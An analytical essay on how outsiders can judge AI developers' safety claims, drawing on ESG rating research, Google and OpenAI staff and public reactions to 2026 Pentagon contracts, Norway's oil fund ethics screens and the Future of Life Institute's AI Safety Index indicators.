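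A developer with a reputation for caution could get easier treatment from a regulator after an accident, but it could also suffer more if the public decides the reputation was false. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether outsiders can connect the bad conduct to a specific promise.

### Empty policies and promises that pull conduct along

Sociologists call it decoupling when an organisation adopts a policy because outsiders expect one but leaves its everyday practice unchanged. John Meyer and Brian Rowan described the pattern in 1977. It can happen without cynicism, because the people who write a code of conduct may have no authority over the people who sign contracts. An AI developer can have a strict usage policy for the public and negotiate different rules with its largest customers, and the staff responsible for each can think they are doing their jobs.

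Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2013) defended "aspirational talk", in which a company announces a standard it doesn't yet meet. The announcement gives staff and critics something to quote back at the company, and its conduct may slowly improve to match. If critics condemn every shortfall as hypocrisy, companies will promise only what they already do.

If a company has decoupled its talk from its conduct, the gap will last until someone outside forces the company to close it. If the talk is aspirational, critics can reasonably be somewhat patient, but only while the gap is shrinking. The Business Roundtable signatories look like a case of decoupling, because their records did not improve relative to their peers after signing.

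### Do bad ratings improve conduct?

Much of the evidence about outside pressure comes from environmental ratings by KLD, a firm that scored companies for socially responsible investors. In *How firms respond to being rated*, Chatterji and Toffel (2010) expected the worst-rated companies to respond most, especially where improvement was cheap or likely to benefit them. According to Boston College's summary of the paper, companies with poor ratings and those in highly regulated industries were more likely to improve.

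Sharkey and Bromley studied the annual toxic chemical emissions of companies that KLD began rating between 2001 and 2004 and of companies it left unrated. Chicago Booth reports that companies responded to being rated whatever their score, and that having more rated competitors affected the emissions of both rated and unrated companies. An index of AI developers might therefore influence companies it doesn't grade.

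A good rating can backfire, however. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (2022) describes research on some of KLD's first ratings, in the early 1990s, which found that companies with favourable ratings went on to perform worse. Perhaps they felt they had done enough, which would be a form of moral licensing. Anyone who grades AI developers should probably worry about what the top-rated company does next as well as the bottom-rated one.

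These findings apply only partly to AI. Toxic emissions are measured in pounds, and a company can cut them by changing a process. Safety has no comparable unit, so a developer with a poor rating may find it easier to publish another policy than to make its models safer. Chemical companies also fear a poor rating partly because a regulator might read it, and most AI developers have had much less to fear from regulators.

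### Google, from Project Maven to classified Gemini

Google is the best-known case of staff forcing a technology company to give up military work. In 2018 it was the Pentagon's partner on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone surveillance footage to help choose targets. Thousands of employees signed a petition, several resigned, and Google's leaders resisted before deciding not to renew the contract (Nolan 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). Google then published the AI principles that contained its pledge on weapons and surveillance.

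The protest led Google to leave Maven and, at least for a while, to be wary of defence projects. But Google signed Project Nimbus in 2021, joined the Pentagon's cloud contract in 2022 and deleted the pledge in 2025. So for several years the pledge was partly an aspiration and partly disconnected from what Google did, and then Google removed the mismatch by changing the pledge.

Google also learned how to avoid another staff revolt. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that the company had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder. Layoffs across the industry also weakened employees' position.

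In late February 2026, staff at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging both companies to refuse the terms that Anthropic was resisting. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported more than 450 signatures, almost 400 of them from Google staff, and Fortune later counted nearly 900. In April, more than 580 people, including over 20 directors and vice-presidents, signed a separate letter asking Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified military work, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. They argued that Google could not monitor its models on networks cut off from the internet, so "trust us" would be the only safeguard.

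AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) put the number of signatures above 600 by 27 April. Google signed the deal within days, and a staff memo described the company as "proudly" working with the US military. The signers were a small share of Google's workforce. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that some other employees hadn't heard of the deal. Many of the others may have supported it.

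Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, had spent two months trying to stop the deal. His *Why I Left Google DeepMind* describes how he lobbied Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and heard from senior managers that the company would not give in. Dean even signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. By Turner's account, Demis Hassabis maintained after the deal was signed that Google's AI principles "haven't changed". Turner clearly has a side in the argument, but his account is firsthand.

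Google's choice was also harder in 2026 than in 2018. Leaving Maven meant letting one contract lapse, and the Pentagon did not retaliate by trying to cut Google off from its other customers. Eight years later Google had just watched it try to do that to Anthropic, and Nolan notes that it could point to the other suppliers that had accepted the same clause. Staff pressure works when keeping a project would harm a company more than dropping it, and by 2026 refusing the Pentagon could do a company great harm.

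Some employees resigned as well as signing letters. A Google director quit over the contracts, as Collins (2026) reported in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’*. So did Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer, according to Biddle (2026) in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*. The main departure at OpenAI was Caitlin Kalinowski, the head of robotics. Resigning is better evidence of conviction than signing a letter, but a handful of resignations does not stop a company from delivering a contract.

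A union could apply more lasting pressure. Nolan reports in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (2026) that 98% of the Communication Workers Union's members at DeepMind backed seeking recognition, though staff as a whole had not voted. They want Google to restore its deleted 2018 pledge, set up an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds. The pledge still has some influence, since staff are organising to restore it more than a year after Google removed it.

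After talks failed, the unions applied on 12 November to the Central Arbitration Committee, the UK body that can order a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). Google DeepMind says it has acted in good faith and listened to both staff who want a union and those who don't. In early December, Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026) expected a vote soon among about 1,200 London employees. If the unions win, their claim to a say in military work will depend on bargaining power, which Google can't remove by editing its website.

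### What the ChatGPT boycott changed

OpenAI's Pentagon deal of 27 February 2026 drew a much louder public reaction than Google's, but it is hard to tell how many people did more than express an opinion. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reports that the "quitGPT" Instagram account gained about 10,000 followers, by its operator's count. Cripps, in *The OpenAI-Anthropic Pentagon Divide and Its Impact on Agency AI Strategy*, writes that over 2.5 million users boycotted ChatGPT. We can't tell from a campaign total like that how many cancelled a subscription, or came back a week later.

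App data are a better guide. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, published estimates from the analytics firm Sensor Tower:

| Measure for ChatGPT | Change |
| --- | --- |
| US uninstalls, Saturday 28 February | up 295% on the day before |
| US downloads, same day | down 13% on the day before |
| US daily users, Saturday 28 February | down 13% on the day before |
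| US daily users, Sunday 1 March | down 2% on the previous week |
| Global daily users, Monday 2 March | up 3% on the day before |

The 295% rise in uninstalls that made headlines started from a low base. If one user in a thousand deletes the app on a normal day, a 295% rise means about four in a thousand do. The 2% drop in users over a week is probably the fairest measure of the immediate damage in the United States, because it doesn't compare a Saturday with a Friday.

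Claude gained far more users in that first week than ChatGPT lost, at least in proportion to its size. Claude's audience was much smaller, so even a modest number of new users looked like a surge.

The longer record is mixed, but the boycott seems to have sped up a shift that was already happening. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) tracks shares of daily users among the leading chatbot apps. Claude's share rose from 1.5% in January to about 4% in February, mostly before the dispute came to a head. It then reached 10% in March, and Apptopia put it at 13.1% in April, which looks like a lasting change in behaviour. ChatGPT's share fell to 38.7% in March, its fourth monthly decline in a row, though its downloads rose 8% that month. TechRadar (2026) reports a different measure, the share of website visits that arrive from each chatbot, on which Claude fell from 2.91% in March to 2.66% in April.

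OpenAI responded before any of this longer record existed. Sam Altman apologised for a deal that looked "sloppy and opportunistic", and on 2 March the company published an amendment tightening the deal's wording on domestic surveillance. Its global user numbers were rising that day, so lost customers can't have been the whole reason. Altman was also facing unhappy staff and a hostile press, and the fix was fairly easy because the Pentagon agreed to it at once. Exposure got OpenAI to change a contract clause in three days, but outsiders don't know whether the new wording changed anything the military does.

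Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Nolan that Google's contract lacks even the guarantee on surveillance that OpenAI's seemed to contain, and that it obliges Google to adjust its safety filters when the government asks. Experts read the contract's general statement against such uses as a wish rather than an obligation. Bullock also warned that OpenAI had published only part of its contract, so the rest could undermine the guarantee.

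OpenAI, which had announced red lines, ended up with tighter published wording than Google, which had deleted its pledge the year before. Defenders of aspirational talk would predict this, because critics could compare OpenAI's announcement with its contract clauses and demand that the two match. But this is only one pair of companies, and OpenAI signed two months before Google, when public attention was on the Anthropic dispute.

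### What the polls measured

On 25 February, before the final break, the pollster Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 American adults for ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank. In the survey, 67% thought technology companies have a responsibility to limit how people use their products even when the government disagrees, and 53% thought companies should have the right to keep their AI out of uses such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Some respondents apparently want companies to behave responsibly but don't support giving them a veto.

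Support became more partisan when pollsters named the two sides. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) surveyed 1,541 registered voters in March, and 47% sided with Anthropic and 31% with Hegseth. Democrats favoured Anthropic by 78% to 4%, while Republicans favoured Hegseth by 62% to 14%. Voters from military families favoured Anthropic by 44% to 35%. Several Pentagon supporters argued that a company that takes a defence contract has accepted the customer's right to use what it bought, and one compared Anthropic to a fork maker that forbids right-handed use.

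The question's wording also affects the result. Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) found praise for Anthropic across party lines, but few people would object to the refusal as the poll worded it. The question described Anthropic as refusing to allow "mass surveillance of Americans" and didn't give the Pentagon's reasons.

By May, Anthropic ranked 15th and OpenAI 68th in the Harris Poll's reputation survey of 100 highly visible companies, according to Axios. Republicans and Democrats rated Anthropic within one point of each other, while OpenAI's partisan gap had grown from one point in 2024 to 12. The dispute may have helped Anthropic's reputation, but a single ranking can't separate its effect from that of Claude's quality or Altman's political connections.

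Public sympathy for Anthropic in one dispute doesn't mean that people have become more willing to believe safety claims. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that 27% of Americans trust businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. Among adults under 30, the figure fell from 30% to 20%. The question covers all businesses, including banks and shops that use AI, so it's only a rough guide to trust in developers.

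### When saying nothing is safer

If exposure punishes only companies that have stated values, it discourages companies from stating them. OpenAI faced a boycott after announcing red lines and signing a contract that did not clearly secure them. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, called the agreement Google signed "strictly weaker" and was disappointed by how little debate it caused. A cautious lawyer at a third company could reasonably conclude that OpenAI's mistake was announcing its red lines.

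Suppose a company gains an amount of trust B by publishing a limit, and has a probability p of breaking it later. If it breaks the limit, it loses H because of public anger. A company that had never promised anything would lose S for the same conduct. Publishing the limit is worthwhile when B is greater than p × (H − S).

Suppose, for illustration, that B is 2, H is 10 and S is 1. A company that expects to break the limit with probability 0.1 should publish, because its expected extra penalty is 0.9, which is less than B. A company that puts the probability at 0.3 should keep quiet, because its expected extra penalty is 2.7, which is more than B. This is partly good, because the penalty discourages promises from companies that are unlikely to keep them. But the second company may be sincere and face more pressure, and the public then loses a promise that the company would have kept with probability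 0.7.

Critics could solve this by going easier on hypocrites, which lowers H, or by being harder on silent companies, which raises S. If S rises to 5, the second company's expected extra penalty falls to 1.5 and it publishes. Lowering H to 6 has the same effect on that decision, but it also reduces the penalty for breaking the promise. Raising S is better because it penalizes the conduct itself more heavily for everyone, including a company such as xAI that has no published limits.

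In practice, raising S means asking the same questions of every developer, whether or not it has made a promise: which military uses it allows, whether it can see what the customer does, and whether it will remove safeguards on request. Journalists find this less rewarding, because a company doing something it never promised not to do makes a weak story. Buyers and raters, however, can treat a missing limit as permission for the use and score the developer accordingly.

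Companies can also reduce the risk of being called hypocrites without giving up their red lines. Like the honest hypocrites, a developer could admit the limits of each red line, including what would make it change the rule. The admission has to come with the promise, because if it comes out in a lawsuit two years later, readers will already have believed the stronger version.

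## What do ESG ratings teach about scoring a whole company?

A rater who marks a developer down for having no limits on military use is scoring the business as well as the models. Investors have bought scores for whole companies since the 1980s, when Vigeo Eiris in France and then KLD in the United States began rating businesses on their social and environmental records. Their successors sell environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings. Economists have spent years working out why these ratings disagree so much, and most of the reasons would apply to a score for AI developers.

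### How raters turn a company into a number

An agency building an ESG rating first chooses categories, such as carbon emissions, labour practices and lobbying. It then picks indicators for each one. For labour practices, it might count the workers who leave each year or the court cases workers bring, and the two can lead to quite different scores. Finally, it weights each category by importance and adds up the scores.

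The agency also has to decide what its score is for. Some raters count only the issues that could affect profits, because their clients are investors. *The Signal in the Noise* (Berg, Jay and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of child labour in an industry where it poses no financial risk, which such a rater might leave out. A company could then score well despite a lot of misconduct, if that misconduct is unlikely to cost its shareholders money.

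*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared the ESG scores that six large agencies gave the same 924 companies in 2014. The average correlation between two agencies was 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement, and pairs ranged from 0.38 to 0.71. (An early draft with five agencies gave an average of 0.61, which some articles still quote.) Credit ratings, which estimate whether a borrower will default, have a correlation of about 0.99 between agencies.

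If the scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.54 means that two agencies rank a random pair of companies in the same order about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance and more than 95% for two credit raters. The agencies agreed most on the environment (0.53), less on social matters (0.42) and least on governance (0.30). A rating of AI developers would mostly cover social matters and governance.

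To find out where the disagreement came from, Berg and colleagues sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into a common list of 65 categories. They then worked out the weights that best reproduced each agency's published scores. Simple weighted sums did this with an accuracy of 79 to 99%, so the agencies' methods were less mysterious than they looked. With all six in the same form, Berg and colleagues could separate three causes of disagreement:

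| Cause | What differs between raters | Share of disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measurement | The indicators for the same category | 56% |
| Scope | The categories they include | 38% |
| Weight | How much each category counts | 6% |

In these data, agreeing on weights would remove very little of the disagreement between ratings. People who argue about ratings still tend to argue about weights, such as whether climate should count for more than labour rights, or catastrophic risk for more than chatbot harm. Two agencies that covered the same issues with the same weights would still often rank companies differently, because they measured those issues differently. Some of the disagreement attributed to measurement may really be about scope, since two indicators in the same category can concern different subjects. But Berg and colleagues got almost the same results when they re-sorted the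 indicators using another organisation's list.

The disagreement among raters also weakens some of the research on how companies respond to being rated, because much of it used KLD's scores. KLD and MSCI, another large agency, agreed least with the other raters. A study may find that KLD's worst-rated companies improved, but another rater might have put different companies at the bottom.

Still, the scores contain some information. In *The Signal in the Noise*, Berg and colleagues estimate that noise makes up more than 60% of a typical score. They predicted one agency's score from the scores of up to seven others, and treated what the agencies had in common as the signal. This probably overstates the signal, because agencies that read the same company brochure will share its mistakes.

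### The rater effect

Part of the measurement problem comes from the raters. Berg and colleagues found that a company with a high score from an agency in one category was more likely to get high scores from that agency in all the others. The rater effect is the part of this pattern that depends on the agency, whose overall view of a company influences its marks on separate items. If the pattern arose only because good companies deserve high marks in every category, every agency should give them high marks.

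The likely cause is that agencies usually assign analysts by company, not by category. One person scores a firm's emissions, its treatment of workers and its lobbying, and the opinion they form of the firm probably influences each score. Shoppers do something similar when they assume that a charitable company makes better products.

Raters of AI developers would find it hard to keep their opinion of a company out of its scores, since most people qualified to judge already have firm views about Anthropic and xAI. Someone who admired Anthropic's refusal in February 2026 might read a vague sentence in its next risk report as an oversight, and the same sentence from xAI as an evasion. Someone who thinks Anthropic's red lines are posturing would make the opposite mistake. Removing company names wouldn't help much, because an expert would recognise each developer's documents within a page. It would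 help more to divide the work by category, so that one person reads every developer's contracts and another reads every developer's test reports, and neither sees the other's scores until both have finished.

### Two firms and five rankings

In a made-up example, a rater scores two developers out of 100 for model testing, contracts and consumer products. Firm A gets 80, 40 and 50, and Firm B gets 60, 70 and 50. Their ranking depends on how the rater combines these scores, which a reader of the final score might never see.

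| The rater's choice | Firm A | Firm B | Leader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Count model testing only | 80 | 60 | A |
| Count all three equally | 56.7 | 60 | B |
| Count all three equally, but score A's contracts by its published policy (80) | 70 | 60 | A |
| Give testing half the weight and the others a quarter each | 62.5 | 60 | A |
| Count all three equally, but let admiration for A add 10 points to its contracts and products | 63.3 | 60 | A |

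The first two rows differ in scope, and the third is about measurement. Firm A has a strict usage policy on its website, which deserves 80, and a looser agreement with its main government customer, which deserves 40. A rater who has only the website will give the firm 80 in good faith. Anthropic's public ban on targeting work, and the separate terms under which the US military reportedly used Claude to identify targets, could produce a similar gap. The fourth row changes only the weights, and the last shows the rater effect.

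An average also lets a company offset a worse score in one area with a better score in another. Firm A can lose ten points on contracts, gain ten on testing and keep its total. Berg and colleagues give the example of a company that scores 60 for its treatment of women and 20 for its treatment of LGBTQ+ people, an average of 40. It could treat women worse and LGBTQ+ people better without changing its average. Most people would find that trade unacceptable, but ESG ratings allow it because they behave almost exactly like weighted averages.

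A minimum score in every category avoids this. If the rater requires at least 50 on everything, Firm A fails because of its contracts, whatever its test results. Whether it should fail depends on what the reader wants to know. A hospital deciding whether to believe A's test reports has little use for a rule about contracts, but an investor who doesn't want to profit from certain weapons may care only about the contracts.

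### Norway's screens

Investors of the second sort often decide which companies to refuse without using a score. A product screen excludes a company for what it makes or sells, often only if those products exceed a set share of its revenue, while a conduct screen excludes it for how it behaves. Norway uses both for its Government Pension Fund Global, which invests the country's oil income and owns shares in more than 7,000 companies.

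The fund has two ethical aims, which the Norwegian parliament has ranked as equally important. One is to earn money for present and future generations, and the other is to avoid investing in companies that cause or contribute to serious ethical violations. From 2004 an independent Council on Ethics investigated companies and recommended whether to exclude them or put them under observation. In recent years the central bank, Norges Bank, has made the decisions. Other countries copied the model.

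The fund's coal and climate rules show how differently the two screens work. The fund can exclude a company that mines more than 20 million tonnes of coal a year or has more than 10,000 megawatts of coal power, and it has excluded over 70 companies under this rule (Tveitdal, 2026, *Vil ikke skjerpe oljefondets klimakrav*). A conduct rule covers "unacceptably high" greenhouse gas emissions, but nobody has set a threshold for what that means. Both rules date from 2016, yet the fund has applied the emissions rule to only four companies, all Canadian. Part of the difference may be that there are more coal companies than exceptional polluters. But an official can apply the coal rule using an annual report, while the emissions rule requires an argument about what is acceptable, which the company will contest.

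The fund screens weapons companies by what they make. It can't own Lockheed Martin or BAE Systems because they help to make nuclear weapons, even though Norway is buying frigates from BAE. In 2020 an earlier committee proposed also excluding companies involved in lethal autonomous weapons, but the 2021 guidelines left these off the list of banned weapons.

### Bulldozers and cloud computing

The conduct screen led to a political dispute in 2025. After an outcry over the fund's investments in companies linked to Israel's war in Gaza, Norges Bank sold some holdings and excluded the American company Caterpillar because the Israeli military used its construction machinery. The US State Department objected. Finance minister Jens Stoltenberg feared that technology companies would be excluded next. According to the investment magazine IPE, the Council on Ethics was already investigating several,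 and a UN rapporteur had named Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon.

Stoltenberg argued that a fund which can't own the world's biggest companies "can hardly remain a global index fund". The fund's six largest shareholdings, all technology companies, made up about 10% of its value. In November 2025 parliament voted to suspend new exclusions while a committee reviewed the rules. In the interim, the Council on Ethics could still warn Norges Bank about a company, and the bank could talk to the company or vote its shares (Norwegian Ministry of Finance, *The Government Follows Up on the Parliament's Decision Regarding the Ethical Framework*, 2025). The council's warnings stayed secret (Council on Ethics, *The Council's activities, 2015–2025*).

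It is also hard to say when a supplier shares responsibility for what its customer does. The economist Tjøtta (2026) explains in *Fra ekspertetikk til folkemoral* that the Norwegian framework compared new cases with familiar ones, and that the familiar case of wrongful complicity was opening the door for a bank robber. A company that builds a bomb for an army planning an unlawful attack is in a fairly similar position to the person who opens the door. Caterpillar sells similar machines to builders everywhere, so its case is harder. A cloud company may not even know whether the army is using its computers to pay salaries or to choose targets.

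### What the 2026 committee proposed

The committee, led by former central bank governor Svein Gjedrem, delivered its report, *Responsible Financial Management* (NOU 2026: 11), on 15 October 2026. The Norwegian School of Economics (NHH), whose professor Alexander Cappelen sat on the committee, summarises the main proposals in *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026). The Council on Ethics would still assess companies independently but would no longer recommend what to do about them. Norges Bank would normally try to change a company's behaviour first, and could exclude it if that failed. The ban on nuclear weapons producers would no longer cover companies based in allied countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers, namely the United States, Britain and France.

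Schjerva (2026) points out in *Belønner vi bølla i det Hvite hus?* that two further proposals matter more for technology companies. First, before excluding a company, Norges Bank would consider whether the fund could stay broad and global without it, and whether the company's home country might retaliate. Second, selling a generic product would not normally be grounds for exclusion, even if the customer used it for serious abuses.

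Supporters of looser rules have a reasonable case. Norway relies on NATO's nuclear deterrent, and Stoltenberg calls it a "paradox" that the country's savings can't go into the companies that make the deterrent credible. Hans Andreas Limi of the right-wing Progress Party finds it meaningless to refuse shares in companies that Norway buys its defences from. He argues that the fund pays for pensions and hospitals and shouldn't be a tool of foreign policy. Someone who thinks deterrence prevents wars could add that the old ban was itself a mistaken political position.

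The critics came mostly from the left, including Stoltenberg's own Labour Party. In News in English's *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (2026), the Greens' Oda Indgaard calls the nuclear proposal "completely crazy", and Raymond Johansen, a Labour veteran who leads the aid group Norwegian People's Aid, thinks that anyone who sees nuclear weapons as an investment opportunity hasn't understood the danger. The centrist Liberals also objected. The head of Amnesty in Norway, quoted in Amnesty International's *Norvège. Des modifications du cadre éthique du fonds souverain*, called the proposals the worst setback for the fund's human rights safeguards in two decades, and feared that some holdings would become too important to exclude. Schjerva describes the same worry as "too big to exclude". The fund's strongest sanction therefore weakens as a company becomes more powerful, even though holding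 it to account matters more.

Some of these objections are stronger than others. The nuclear exception changes a value judgement in a way voters can see, and it applies to every company in the same position. The size test is harder to defend, because it could clear a company for reasons unrelated to its conduct. It also fits awkwardly with the UN's guiding principles on business and human rights, which apply to companies of every size and which Stoltenberg told the trade union confederation LO would underpin the new framework. Those principles do support trying to influence a company before ending the relationship, so putting engagement first is easier to justify.

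Separating the finding from the decision is useful because the council can judge whether a company contributes to abuses without worrying about pensions, and the bank can weigh the pensions without pretending the abuses didn't happen. But the benefit depends on publishing the finding. Tollersrud (2026) reports in *Mer butikk, mindre etikk?* that the council's advice would stay confidential, while Norges Bank would go on publishing its exclusions and the reasons for them. Outsiders would then never learn that the bank had kept a company the council judged harshly. The argument for discretion is that a public warning from a fund this size can hurt a company badly and may end useful talks with it. Publishing the finding after a year or two would protect those talks and still let outsiders see it.

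None of this is final. The government has still to consult on the report and make its own proposal to parliament.

### New rules for raters and arms makers

The European Union has regulated ESG raters since 2 July 2026, when Regulation 2024/3005 began to apply. Raters that do business in the EU need permission from the European Securities and Markets Authority or a recognised equivalent. They must publish their methods and state whether a rating measures the risks to a company, the company's effect on the world, or both. A rater that merges the environmental, social and governance parts into one score must disclose the weights. Raters must also keep any consulting business in a separate legal entity.

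The regulation doesn't define a good company, and it bars public authorities from interfering with the content of ratings. Berg and colleagues recommended much the same in 2023. They wanted regulators to standardise what companies disclose and let raters compete, because a single official method would lock in today's flaws and give companies a target to manipulate. Disclosing weights will probably help least, because differences in weights explain little of the disagreement between raters. Publishing methods could help a lot if it shows whether each indicator measures a company's policy or its conduct. The EU has followed the advice on company disclosure less well, since it has cut the number of companies that must publish sustainability reports.

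European investors have become more willing to invest in defence. Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, many funds with a sustainable label refused companies that earned more than 5 or 10% of their revenue from weapons. In 2025 the fund managers Allianz Global Investors and UBS Asset Management dropped such limits for many of their sustainable funds. That June, the European Commission said that its sustainable finance rules don't prevent investment in defence, and proposed that the rules single out only weapons banned by international treaties, such as cluster munitions and chemical weapons.

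Investors had come to see the arms makers' products differently, though the companies themselves hadn't reformed. Some investors now regard financing Europe's defence as a social good, while others still refuse to do it, for reasons that are no worse than they were in 2021. A company's removal from an exclusion list can therefore reflect a change in the list keepers' views more than a change in the company. The same is true when a rater starts or stops marking AI developers down for military contracts.

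### Which lessons carry over to AI developers

Credit ratings are probably the most useful contrast. Credit raters agree because they are all predicting the same event, a default, and can later see whether it happened. ESG raters have no such event to predict. Safety credibility falls somewhere in between, because the public sometimes learns that a safety claim was false. A rater could define its score as the chance that a developer's claim will fail when somebody checks it, and then track how accurate its scores were. The weight it gives to military contracts would then depend on whether developers with such contracts make more false claims about their models.

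Raters of AI developers would improve slowly, because credit agencies have thousands of defaults to learn from, while there are perhaps a dozen leading AI developers and nobody can check their most important claims. Agreement between raters wouldn't prove them right either, since the big credit agencies mostly agreed about American mortgage securities before 2008 and were wrong.

ESG agencies cover thousands of companies, so their clients need something short, but nobody needs a single number to compare twelve AI developers. A parent can look at the record on consumer products, a hospital at the testing, and a pacifist at the contracts. No set of weights would suit all three, and Berg and colleagues note that even a vote may not settle such differences, because a majority can prefer the first option to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. Separate scores avoid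 this problem and make it easier to see when a good score in one area has raised the others.

Missing data needs more care than ESG agencies have given it. At Trucost, a large data provider, about 80% of the figures for companies' own emissions and purchased energy are estimates that fill in for missing reports, as are about 95% of the figures for emissions elsewhere in the supply chain. Estimating a cement works' emissions from similar companies may be tolerable, but estimating the terms of a classified contract that way would be close to worthless, because the terms vary by company and those differences are what the score is meant to capture. It is more honest to record the terms as "unknown" and note who withheld them.

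Product screens work poorly for AI developers. The ceiling of Google's 2025 Pentagon contract was less than 0.1% of the annual revenue of its parent company, Alphabet. A screen that excluded companies earning 10% or more of their revenue from defence would pass Google and exclude Mistral, whose defence share is at least that high, even if Google's models were doing far more military work. The percentage measures how much a company depends on military customers, which is relevant to its incentives, but it is a poor measure of what the company supplies to them. The product is also hard to classify, since the same model may summarise both invoices and intercepted messages.

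Norway's distinction between generic and specific products may be more useful, though applying it depends heavily on details that outsiders rarely see. A public chatbot is generic even when a soldier uses it, but a model that its developer has trained to refuse less for one military customer looks much more specific, as does a contract that posts the developer's engineers to a combatant command.

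A conduct screen suits safety claims better, because it can ignore what a company sells. For example, a hospital or regulator could refuse unverified test results from any developer that has published a claim it had reason to know was false. A maker of weapons software with an honest record would pass. The screen would need someone independent to establish the facts, as the Council on Ethics did. It would also run into Norway's problem of size, since a buyer with three possible suppliers can't easily refuse two of them. Such a buyer could still punish an offender by requiring outside verification instead of excluding it.

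ESG ratings also tend to blur what a company does with what difference it makes. Berg and colleagues imagine a small town that runs entirely on hydroelectric power until Amazon buys all of it for a data centre. Amazon reports zero emissions, and the town switches to coal. Something similar happened when the Pentagon dropped Anthropic. Anthropic's record on military contracts now looks stricter, but the work has gone to ChatGPT and Grok, so its refusal may not have reduced military AI. That matters to someone who wants less military AI, but not to someone deciding whether to believe Anthropic's next promise.

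## How do current AI safety ratings treat military work and other products?

At least one safety rating already scores part of a developer's portfolio. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute added two indicators to its *AI Safety Index*, one on military work and one on harmful incidents involving a company's products.

### How the Index reaches a grade

The Summer 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. Information Sharing has ten indicators, Current Harms has nine and Risk Assessment has six. Safety Frameworks, Existential Safety, and Governance and Accountability have four each. The institute's staff gathered the evidence, mostly from company documents, benchmark results and news reports. They also sent out a survey, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered.

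Seven outside experts graded the companies, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the governance researcher Robert Trager and Sneha Revanur, founder of the campaign group Encode. For each domain they covered, they read the evidence and gave every company a single letter grade, without grading individual indicators. The institute set no fixed weights, so each reviewer decided how much a benchmark result counted relative to a lawsuit. The institute then converted the letters to points (4.0 for an A, 2.0 for a C, 0 for an F), averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, and averaged the six domain scores.

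| Company | Overall grade | Overall score | Current Harms | Current Harms, Winter 2025 | Safety Frameworks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C | C- | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D- | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | C- | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | C- | D+ | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F | F | D |
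| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D- | D+ | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | not graded | F |

The winter column comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), in which the Current Harms domain had seven indicators. The institute then added the two new indicators to that domain. Grades there rose for Anthropic, OpenAI, Z.ai and Alibaba and fell for Meta and DeepSeek. The two editions tested different models, and Trager joined the panel in between, so nobody can tell how much the new indicators contributed, but they clearly didn't lower the grade of every company that sells to armies.

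### What the new indicators ask

The "Military Use of AI" indicator covers how far a company supplies or develops AI for military purposes, and its policies, transparency and safeguards for that work. The institute includes it because a failure in military use can kill people or escalate a conflict, defence contracts can tempt a company to put speed ahead of safety, and outsiders need to know whether companies honour their red lines.

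These reasons raise different questions. How much a company sells to armies is a fact about its customers, the quality of its safeguards reflects its competence, and whether it keeps to its red lines is mostly a matter of honesty. A company might do a lot of military work, carefully and within its red lines. A reviewer using the definition would have no way to decide whether that company deserves an A or an F.

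The marking scale doesn't settle it either. An A in Current Harms means no meaningful safety failures and strong resistance to attacks on the model, an F means widespread failures and weak safeguards, and no grade mentions contracts or customers. The institute says the domain covers "demonstrated safety outcomes rather than commitments or processes", but most of the military evidence consists of contracts and policy statements.

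Each of the nine companies has an entry listing its known deals and public stance. The institute warned its reviewers that some items were official contracts and others were claims the companies dispute. The reviewers could read about Anthropic's signed agreements and published refusal, while for DeepSeek they had allegations by US officials and the fact that a Chinese arms maker had used its model. Grading both companies on one scale therefore means comparing Anthropic's documented record with suspicions about DeepSeek.

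The other new indicator, "Major Safety Incidents & Response", covers reported cases in which a company's AI products caused or could have caused serious harm, and what the company did next. The institute wanted to check companies' safety claims against actual events. OpenAI's list is the longest. Besides the lawsuits over self-harm and the Tumbler Ridge shooting, it includes South Korean prosecutors' allegation that a woman asked ChatGPT about lethal mixtures before poisoning three men, two of whom died. Florida's attorney general also opened a criminal investigation over advice that ChatGPT allegedly gave a gunman at Florida State University. OpenAI replied that the chatbot gave factual answers that anyone could find online.

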